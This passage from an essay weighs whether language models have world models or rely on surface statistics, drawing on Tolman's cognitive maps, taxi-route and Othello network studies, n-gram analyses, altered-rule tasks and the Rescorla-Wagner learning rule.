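The experiment forced detours but closed no streets. The resident's list would still work after a detour, because it has an entry for wherever the walker ends up, but it would fail if a street closed. The networks trained on shortest routes therefore did worse than a complete list of turns would have done. A list for Manhattan needs about 21 million entries, one for each pair of location and destination, and the shortest-route training text had about 120 million tokens. The networks may have seen many of these pairs in training, but they could not use what they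 had learned when they reached a place by an unfamiliar series of turns. Knowledge limited in this way is close to what Tolman called a strip map.

The random-walk network did much better, but Vafa and colleagues doubted that it had the right map either. They reconstructed the map its routes implied and found streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also tested whether the network accepts the same continuations for two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The random-walk network passed only about half the time. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

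### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* after examining the random-walk network's internal activations. They averaged the activations for each intersection to get a direction representing it. With these directions, they identified the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

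They then "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but requiring a different move. When the taxi was at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of cases when they used the directions of random intersections instead.

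The network also represents streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activation direction for an intersection and gave the network a move. For 77 percent of streets, the direction that then grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

The network can make illegal turns even with an accurate map, because it may lose track of the taxi's location. It has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. The signal for the true location is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far off, and the network may then act as though the taxi were somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened this signal after each move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In a severe detour test, success rose only from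 63 to 72 percent, so a weak signal is not the whole explanation.

This account also fits the test failures on pairs of routes that lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 such pairs. In every pair, they found the correct shared intersection in the activations after both routes, including in the 94 pairs whose continuations failed the test.

Research on the random-walk network also addresses Guthrie's complaint that Tolman's maps left the rat buried in thought, with no account of how it acts. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass" in the network's activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination and makes legal moves in that direction more likely. When they set the compass to north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The compass is closer to Tolman's 1946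 rule of approaching the straight line to the goal than to the resident's method of numbering every place.

The network trained on shortest routes also has a compass, but its map is poor. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 percent of its intersections. Vafa and colleagues had earlier identified the right intersection 91 percent of the time, but they used a different type of probe, a linear one, and their figure is a share of locations along the test rides rather than of intersections. The random-walk network did better on both measures.

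Tolman thought that too many repetitions of one route make maps narrow. The taxi networks fit that idea, since the one trained on random walks had a better map than the one trained on shortest routes. But the random-walk network was also much larger and had far more training text. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the network trained on altered distances was just as large and had a poor map.

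### What counts as a map

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a map. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues use a formal standard based on behavior, under which a network recovers the world only if it can produce every valid sequence and no invalid one. Tolman's rats would also fail a standard like that, since most of them missed the short cut. The study's scores measure how far a network falls short of the standard.

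Researchers who look inside networks usually apply a weaker standard than the behavioral one. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, such as the current board. Beckmann and colleagues also require the network to use the representation, which the teleportation test is meant to show. The random-walk network has a map by this standard, even though it doesn't meet the behavioral one.

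In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the effects of actions, so that a system can try them out internally before acting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argued in 2022 that models that generate text token by token lack world models in principle. In the taxi network's representation of streets, an intersection and a move activate the next intersection, which is a small counterexample to their claim. But Manhattan has a finite number of places and each move has one fixed result, so the claim may still be right about messier worlds.

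People who hold that networks rely on surface statistics often count something as a map only if it works outside the conditions of training. That is reasonable, and Tolman asked the same of his rats. But a system that has a map can still fail because it can't find its place on the map or can't use it, and behavior alone may not show whether a failure came from one of these problems or from having no map.

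### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can put what it learned to a new use. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained those orbits and applied to other problems. Vafa's team trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly.

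The researchers then trained the network a little further, on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, and checked the forces it predicted elsewhere. They were poor. With more examples, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

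The network seems to have learned either something more like Kepler's geometry than Newton's physics or a collection of separate rules. But the test may have required information that the network hardly had. The gravitational force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass is hard to infer from a record of positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun.

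The study applied the same approach to Othello. It gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether the network gave the same label to different games that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703, no better than an untrained one at 0.708. The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They concluded that networks group together boards that allow the same next moves and often recover only "enough of" the board to identify those moves.

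A map that groups states by their legal moves is, in Tolman's terms, comprehensive for choosing legal moves and narrow for anything else. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. In that network, the grouping coexists with an accurate map and even protects it, since confusing two such intersections doesn't produce an illegal turn. So grouping by legal moves is not good evidence that a network has no map.

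### Large language models

The best evidence on general-purpose models comes from Qin and colleagues, who studied eleven models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. They tested the models' answers about family trees and similar relationships, and also edited the models' activations.

Qin and colleagues gave a model the text "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and, separately, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The model answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol. If the model stored each relationship as a tag on a name, the tag "has mother Daisy" should have moved with Eve, and the model should have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, so the model represents that place separately from the name of whoever fills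 it, a structure that a bare association between two names would not have.

Qin and colleagues tested whether a model works out how people are related as it reads, or stores the individual links and combines them when asked. In one text, "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In another, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", she is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for "Carol" from the sister version into the granddaughter version. If these activations recorded Carol's position in the whole family, the model should then call her a sister. It generally still treated her as a granddaughter, though in some conditions, mostly with family trees, the answers shifted toward the other version.

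The models therefore rely mainly on separate links, which they join when a question requires them to. The town resident's map works the same way, though it isn't a picture with everything in position. The associative reading also remains possible, because the links are pairwise and the model looks up names in each direction separately. Qin and colleagues edited a few of these lookups and got a model to answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy, although no single family tree fits both answers.

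These are short chains of three people or things, and the largest models in the study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose activations outside researchers usually can't inspect. Behavioral tests don't need that access, but the ones closest to Tolman's question are old. In the 2024 taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" lead to the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on this consistency test, where 1 is perfect. The taxi network shows that a model can score low on such a test for reasons other than lacking a map.

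Ida Momennejad and colleagues borrowed more directly from Tolman in CogEval (2023), an evaluation of cognitive maps and planning in language models. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites a version whose title ends "No emergent planning". Beckmann and colleagues count CogEval among the evaluations that reveal limitations in adaptive planning. It is a fair warning that writing fluent directions isn't enough reason to credit the models of 2023 with maps, but we can't infer from it how models from 2026 would do.

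*Latent learning* (2025) proposes that *episodic memory*, a store of particular experiences, makes the kind of latent learning Blodgett found in rats easier for both animals and transformers. Slow learning, such as the gradual adjustment of a network's weights, may tie knowledge more closely to the task or format in which the system first learned it. The poor transfer from orbits to forces would fit that proposal. Qin and colleagues' models had every relationship in the prompt when answering, whereas Blodgett's rats had to remember what they had learned from one day to the next.

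## How far training-text statistics predict new output

Researchers can test the surface-statistics claim without looking inside a model. If the claim is true, a table of word and word-sequence frequencies from the training text should predict what the model does with new text. But researchers have the training text only for small or open models, so the most literal tests are on models much weaker than the ones people now use.

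### Rules made of word counts

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained one transformer with 160 million weights on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories and another with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. He then tried to match their predictions on new text using only counts from the training text.

An ordinary n-gram rule looks up the last few tokens exactly. Nguyen's rules could keep each recent token, drop it, or let any other token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text. Another counts what followed "the dog", and another what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog". Each rule gives the next token $t$ the probability

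$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } t \text{ followed the pattern}}{\text{number of times anything followed the pattern}}.$$

Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's at each position in the new text, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely next token. He also tried a single fixed rule, which always uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training text. The table shows how often each method's most likely token matched the model's.

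| Tokens of context | Stories, best rule each time (%) | Stories, fixed rule (%) | Wikipedia, best rule each time (%) | Wikipedia, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 54 | 49 | 49 | 43 |
| 5 | 69 | 55 | 59 | 44 |
| 7 | 78 | 57 | 65 | 44 |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best-rule figures for seven tokens rise to 79 percent on the stories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. These are high scores for such crude rules. The model predicted the actual next token of a story only about 70 percent of the time.

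But whoever picks the best rule chooses from several hundred after seeing the model's prediction, much as Skinner could name the relevant property of the painting once he had heard "Dutch". The fixed rule, which makes its prediction beforehand, matched only 57 and 44 percent of the model's predictions. On Wikipedia, it hardly improved with more than three tokens of context.

Nguyen says his rules describe the model's predictions but don't explain them, because an explanation would tell us in advance which rule applies. With enough rules, one of them could match any token the model ranked first, so he also compared the rules with the model's full set of probabilities. The average distance fell from 0.74 to 0.27 as he added context, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. He found that some rule tends to fit well wherever models trained on the same text in different orders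 agree with one another, even if the context is rare, so an investigator can tell where a rule is likely to fit but not which one.

The list of rules also grows quickly. Nguyen counts 2 rules for one token of context, 34 for up to four and 233 for up to six, all of which need counts from the training text. The tables for seven tokens could hold more than three billion entries by his upper bound, about twenty times the number of the model's weights. The rules would still fail to predict the model's top-ranked token about a fifth of the time in children's stories. Nguyen doesn't expect such literal rules to account for the best current models, which can write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

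### One formula for every word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided the choice among rules by using the same formula for every word $w$:

$$\log P(w) \approx a + b \log F(w) + c \log G(w) + d\,S(w).$$

Here $F$ is how common the word is in the training text, $G$ is its probability given the four preceding words, estimated from the counts, and $S$ is how close its meaning is to the words before it. They fitted $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to each of more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. The largest model had 12 billion weights. The test sentences were not in the training text.

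At its best, early in training, the formula accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, mainly because the model had learned little except which words are common. That share then fell, but after the first few training steps it never dropped below half, even for the largest models. The formula also predicted log-probabilities for words left out of the fitting, accounting for almost the same share of the variation.

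Predicting half the variation with three quantities is a notable result. However, the guesses of any good predictor of English, including a person, would correlate with these quantities, because a word that has often followed a phrase will probably follow it again. $S$ is also calculated from lists of numbers that represent words by the other words that appear near them, which makes it closer to Pereira's hidden classes than to surface statistics such as word counts.

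The trend is more informative than the size of the correlation. The formula's fit fell most for the largest models, late in training, as they began to beat smaller ones on standard tests. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar decline with size. The correlation between a model's predictions and counts of five-word sequences was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Surface statistics therefore describe small and partly trained models best. They still affect larger models, which assign common words higher probabilities than the preceding words justify.

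### Copied text and leaked tests

A model could also do better than these formulas by repeating longer passages. In 2021 a team led by the linguist Thomas McCoy compared text written by GPT-2 and three smaller models with the text they had trained on. The team used human writing as a baseline, because people repeat short phrases too. The models' text was less novel than the human text in short-range structure, such as which word depends on which, but at least as novel in whole sentence structures. The models sometimes copied at length, in a few cases more than 1,000 words. Copying therefore accounts for some passages but not for the models' output in general, even for models of that generation.

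Copying matters most in tests. If the questions and answers in a benchmark, or standard test set, are online, a model may have trained on them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found a high share of such leaked items in common benchmarks. If 40 of 100 questions have leaked, and a model recalls all 40 answers but can solve only half of the other questions, it scores 70, although it would score 50 on new questions.

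Researchers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training text for long runs of words from the test. Ruis and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions escaped this search and still affected scores, so a question may not be new to the model even if the search finds no match. A leak also doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer, because it might have solved the question anyway. A high score on a leaked benchmark is therefore poor evidence for or against novel behavior.

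### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the task is one way around leaks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each while keeping the method the same. They asked models to add in base nine, write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

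In base ten, 27 + 36 is 63. In base nine it is 64, because 7 + 6 makes one nine and four units, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same, but a pupil of the kind Suppes described, who had learned only the 200 base-ten combinations, would write 63 in both cases. Wu and colleagues also asked easy control questions, such as which number comes after a given one, to check that a model had understood the changed rule.

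"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on familiar tasks with altered rules. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently much worse than on the usual versions. Only part of their skill carried over to the new rules.

Wu and colleagues expected a model with a general method to do about equally well on both versions. That is a demanding standard, since a person who understands addition would also make more mistakes in base nine, for lack of practice. The altered tasks were not entirely new, because base nine occurs in textbooks, and Wu and colleagues did not claim that they were. The drop in performance shows that practice matters, as it does for anything that learns. On a purely surface account, a model should fail wherever the familiar answer is wrong, and the models did better than that.

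Later work has tested harder kinds of "what if" question without repeating this comparison. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes between running a program with a changed input and working out what would have happened in a particular past run. If a program doubles a hidden number and adds the input, and an input of 3 produced 13, then finding what an input of 4 would have produced requires first inferring that the hidden number was 5, then calculating 14. Models trained for reasoning, such as o4-mini, were nearly perfect at running the changed program but answered less than half of the questions about past runs correctly.

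*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about imagined changes to the world. The models were far from perfect, but they did better in science and technology, where the consequences follow more stable mechanisms. These results show weaknesses but don't specifically favor a surface account, because both tasks add steps that are hard for other reasons, and near-perfect scores on changed programs are difficult to get from familiar answers.

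### Common answers and rare ones

The most convincing statistical explanations of model behavior are those that someone stated before the test. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained on next-word prediction should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They also expected it to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. Their results for GPT-4 included these:

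| Task | Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer is a probable sentence | 51 |
| | The answer is an improbable one | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a probable sentence | 97 |
| | The answer is an improbable one | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The usual version | 42 |
| | A rare version | 23 |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

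This explanation was testable, because McCoy and colleagues fixed their measure of probability beforehand, and accuracy could have turned out the same whether the correct output was likely or unlikely text. But it explains only differences in accuracy, not how the model gets any answers right. If GPT-4 reverses a list correctly 53 percent of the time when the result is an unlikely string of words, word frequencies can't have supplied the answer, because they favor other strings. GPT-4 must have had an unreliable way of reversing lists, and probable text filled in where that method failed, much as a person reading a smudged letter does better when the sentence makes sense.

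OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, had extra training for reasoning, so it could be used to test whether the effect came only from next-word prediction. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 percent accuracy, against 100 percent for the first letter. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", o1 did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also tended to write more intermediate reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

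*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests how word frequency affects models' grammatical judgments, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with words of varying rarity. Averaged over seven models, accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell from 80 percent with common words to 66 percent with very rare ones, but accuracy on a construction with "there" rose from 86 to 89 percent. If the models had only surface statistics to go on, very rare words should have pushed accuracy toward 50 percent, the rate for guessing, in both constructions. *FreqBLiMP* attributes the pattern to an interaction between rarity, the words each construction allows, and how familiar the construction is.

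When Roitblat asked ChatGPT about a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead, it answered that they weighed the same, which is correct for the familiar riddle with a pound of each. Its answer included the correct conversion, 2.20462 pounds to the kilogram, but a model that worked from the conversion would not have concluded that the weights were the same. The statistical explanation accounts for this 2024 error better than any alternative.

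We would learn little from a correct answer by a current model, since Roitblat's essay has been public since 2024 and later models may have trained on his question and his discussion of it. A new variation is a better test. Asked to compare a kilogram of feathers with two pounds of lead, a model that follows the familiar riddle should say that they weigh the same. One that converts the units should say that the feathers are heavier by about a fifth of a pound. Asked about half a kilogram of lead and a pound of feathers, it should say that the lead is heavier by about a tenth of a pound.

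Roitblat sees the same pattern in arithmetic. Larger models get more of the digits right in three-digit sums, while a smaller model might answer 123 + 456 with 479 instead of 579. He argues that someone using the ordinary method would not make such errors. But a person adding column by column can easily get one column wrong and the other two right. Telling a faulty method from remembered fragments would require comparing error rates in sums with and without carrying, or finding out what in the training text the answers depend on.

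### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis and colleagues tried to trace a language model's answers to its training documents. The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation that estimates how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.

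Researchers took five million documents from the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they prepared 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions. The mathematics questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. They then ranked the documents by their influence on each answer.

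The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the five million documents. The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to different mathematical questions of the same kind. For questions about slopes, these documents often contained the formula or code that calculates it.

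So the mathematical answers were not copies. The slope between (1, 2) and (3, 8) is the rise of 6 divided by the run of 2, and a document that explains this method is useful for any pair of points. If the answers had come from a list of separate question-and-answer habits, each would have depended mostly on documents about the same numbers.

The study has several limits. The five million documents were a small sample of what the models had trained on and could easily have left out an important one. Ruis and colleagues also used only mathematical tasks on which the models were at least 80 percent accurate, and the documents helped only within one type of task. This fits the careful skeptic's view that models succeed on tasks close to their training examples, as slope questions are to other slope questions. But slope questions are close because they share a method, and recognizing a shared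 method requires more than matching words.

### Problems that nobody had solved

If a problem has never been solved, the training text contains no answer to copy. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of an unreleased model's claimed results on such problems, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. One claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2.

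Mathematicians have not confirmed the best-known claims, and the independent panel OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first corrections, which came within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

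For many of the proofs, OpenAI released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because a proof that only resembles a correct one fails the check. The check doesn't establish whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, or whether the result is new, so experts still have to read the papers, which may be slow. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee. A senior colleague of hers tried to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting, and said he would have rejected it at once as a referee because he couldn't follow it.

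If a good share of the checked proofs hold up, neither copying nor surface statistics would explain them. Changing a minus sign to a plus barely alters a proof's word frequencies, yet a single wrong sign ruined one of OpenAI's papers. A long proof contains many such choices, and a system couldn't get them all right using only the frequencies of short sequences. The withdrawn papers show that the model also sometimes gets them wrong and produces text that only looks like a proof.

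A correct result may not be new, because an "open" problem may already have a solution in a paper that nobody connected with it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but the solutions weren't new. With 372 groups of results to check, specialists will need some time to rule out earlier solutions in each case.

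In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Channel 24 reports that two mathematicians who had worked on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation is true, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

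Even a correct and new proof wouldn't show how the model found it. The model might have tried many arguments and kept the one that passed a check, as AlphaEvolve does, or combined known methods in the way Ruis and colleagues' findings suggest. Human mathematicians do both. A skeptic who says that every proof lies close to some method in the training text must specify how close is close enough and name an open problem too far away for the model to solve. Outsiders can't yet assess how much guidance the model received, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

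## What associative learning achieved after behaviorism

Behaviorism's decline is weak evidence against "just statistics" accounts if a better associative theory could succeed where Hull's and Skinner's did not. Psychologists later built better associative theories, and the best known has almost the same learning rule that engineers now use to train language models.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

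In 1972, thirteen years after Chomsky's review, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for classical conditioning. Each cue, such as a click or a light, has an associative strength $V$, which measures how strongly the animal expects food when it meets that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue $i$ that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum V\right).$$

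Here $\lambda$ is the most strength the outcome can support, say 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. $\sum V$ is the total strength of all the cues present, which represents how much the animal already expects food. The difference, $\lambda - \sum V$, is the *prediction error*. $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable cue $i$ is, and $\beta$ is how quickly animals learn about that outcome.

Suppose $\alpha_i\beta$ is 0.5 and a click starts with a strength of 0. The first pellet produces an error of 1, so the click's strength rises to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5, so the strength rises to 0.75. Learning slows as the food becomes less surprising.

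The Rescorla-Wagner rule sums the predictions of all the cues present, whereas older theories counted pairings. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light to the noise. The light now accompanied every shock, but the rats learned little fear of it. According to the rule, the noise already predicts the shock, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost no associative strength.

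The rule also makes a counterintuitive prediction. If experimenters train a click and a light separately until each has a strength of 1, then present them together with the usual single reward, the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, so both cues should lose strength even though the reward comes every time. Experimenters have observed this loss in rats. The explanation is neither stretched nor empty, because its terms keep their meanings and the result could have contradicted it.

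### The error in next-token training

A next-token predictor learns from an error of the same form. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary,

$$\text{error}_t = y_t - p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, and the target $y_t$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others.

When the small model in the earlier example gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the error for "Paris" was 0.8. It fell to about 0.45 after one update and about 0.25 after the second. Learning slows here too, as the right token becomes less surprising.

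In a network with a single layer, a token's score is the sum of the weights from the words present in the context. Each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\, (y - p),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The target $y$ corresponds to Rescorla and Wagner's $\lambda$, the prediction $p$ to $\sum V$, and the step size $\eta$ to $\alpha_i\beta$. Computer scientists call the general form the delta rule. Rothschild quotes Rescorla's own remark of 1988 that it is "virtually identical" to his model. One difference is that the network converts the sum into a probability, so its prediction can't exceed 1.

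### Cues that nobody listed

The similarity doesn't extend to networks with many layers. The Rescorla-Wagner rule adds the strengths of separate cues, which can't capture some patterns. Suppose food follows a click alone and a light alone, but never the two together. The click and the light each need a strength of 1, so the rule gives 2 for the pair, when the correct value is 0. No strengths fit all three cases, yet animals can learn this pattern.

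A theorist can keep the rule by treating "click with light" as a third cue with a strength of −2. This works here, but 20 cues form more than a million combinations. If the theorist adds a combination only after seeing that an animal has learned it, the theory grows like the town resident's list of exceptions.

A network with a layer between its input and output can learn to detect a combination of cues. If each of two cues adds 1 to the output, a middle-layer unit that is active only when both are present, with a connection of −2 to the output, brings the total to $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Training creates such units by *backpropagation*, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. If the output error is −0.8 and the unit's connection to the output is −0.5, the unit receives an error of $-0.8 \times -0.5 = 0.4$. Its incoming weights then change so that it responds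 more strongly next time.

The psychologist's rule adjusts links from cues that an experimenter has listed, while a deep network also learns what to treat as a cue. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than transition probabilities. But a large enough model trained on enough text with the same kind of error learns the language.

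The transformer's attention mechanism departs further from classical associationism. In the single-layer network, a word adds the same amount to a token's score whatever the other words are, whereas attention makes each earlier token's influence depend on the rest of the context. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, asked ChatGPT for a story about an ant sinking an aircraft carrier. After writing "shocked and amazed by", ChatGPT supplied the name "Alex", which it had last used dozens of words earlier. A table of word sequences would have needed an entry for that whole stretch to do the same.

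### Learning from rewards that come late

Reinforcement learning in computers also descends from conditioning theory. A chess program wins or loses only at the end of the game, so it gets no sign of which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, solves this by training the program to predict the outcome from every position. The error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

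where $V(s)$ is the predicted value of the present position, $s'$ is the next position, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This is Rescorla and Wagner's error with a new target. The program's own next prediction, plus any reward, takes the place of $\lambda$.

Suppose the program values one position at 0.5 and the next at 0.7. If we ignore discounting, the error is 0.2, so the program raises its value for the earlier position before anyone has won. Over many games, this carries credit back from the final moves to the opening. In 1994 Gerald Tesauro used the method in a backgammon program, and DeepMind later built on it for video games, chess and Go. Some of the reinforcement learning that companies use on chatbots is simpler and scores whole answers.

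Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine release in mammals also follows a prediction error of this kind. Dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, but once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead. The discovery supports the associative tradition more than it supports Hull. A game-playing program that learns how promising each position is, and uses those values to choose moves, has something closer to Tolman's expectancies than to Hull's habits.

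### Rothschild's new associationism

In the June 2026 draft of his paper, Rothschild argues that these successes vindicate a modest associationism. Engineers have handled very different problems by training networks to make predictions and correcting their errors. To generate images, they add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. For language, they train a network to predict the next token. Associationists had claimed that one gradual, error-driven process could work in every domain, and deep learning is evidence that it can work in many.

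As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild responds by pointing to systems that now beat people at Go, solve Olympiad problems and write poems.

Rothschild argues that almost any problem can be given some error signal, and that the finding is how many problems turn out to be learnable from one in practice. This is a reply to the objection that a sufficiently flexible learner's success is uninformative because it can be trained to do anything. Some problems remain out of reach. General-purpose networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them, unless someone builds in special help. The planetary network, for example, predicted orbits but not forces.

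Sutton doubts that animals learn this way. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said in a 2025 interview, meaning that no one gives animals the right answers. Rothschild replies that each moment of experience can serve as the right answer for the prediction made just before it, as the next token does in a text.

It is less clear that the word "associationism" still fits. Associations were links between stimuli, ideas or responses, and a weight between two hidden units need not link any of these. The term would be empty if it covered every kind of learning from experience. Rothschild's version excludes some kinds, such as learning by forming and testing explicit hypotheses, so it keeps some content, though less than Hull's.

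His most important claim for the precedent is that what associationist training produces "is not itself associationist." Training changes the weights slowly over vast amounts of text, but the trained network then handles a new problem quickly, in a way that looks to him more like reasoning than conditioning. That resemblance is weak evidence. The editing experiments on Othello and taxi networks are better evidence, because they showed that the networks use internal representations of boards and street maps.

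A gradual, error-correcting rule can produce systems that behave correctly in cases outside their training, which undermines one reading of the claim that associative processes can't explain novel behavior. The claim holds up better for learned mechanisms that consist only of direct links between observable items. So an opponent of "just statistics" can no longer argue that the training is too simple to produce anything but such links, and a defender can't infer from the training that links are all it produced.

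### Whether language models vindicate Skinner

*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, goes further than Rothschild. It claims that language models show that language can be learned from experience, and that reinforcement plays a crucial role.

The first claim is well supported if it is only about what is possible. The order of training is evidence against the second. GPT-2 usually chose the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet", though it had trained only on next-word prediction, without rewards. Developers used reinforcement later, in chatbots, to make an already fluent model more useful.

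Next-token training differs from reinforcing a rat's bar presses. The rat has to press the bar before a pellet can strengthen the press, whereas training raises the probability of the correct token whether or not the model would have produced it. Counting every correction as reinforcement would stretch the term again.

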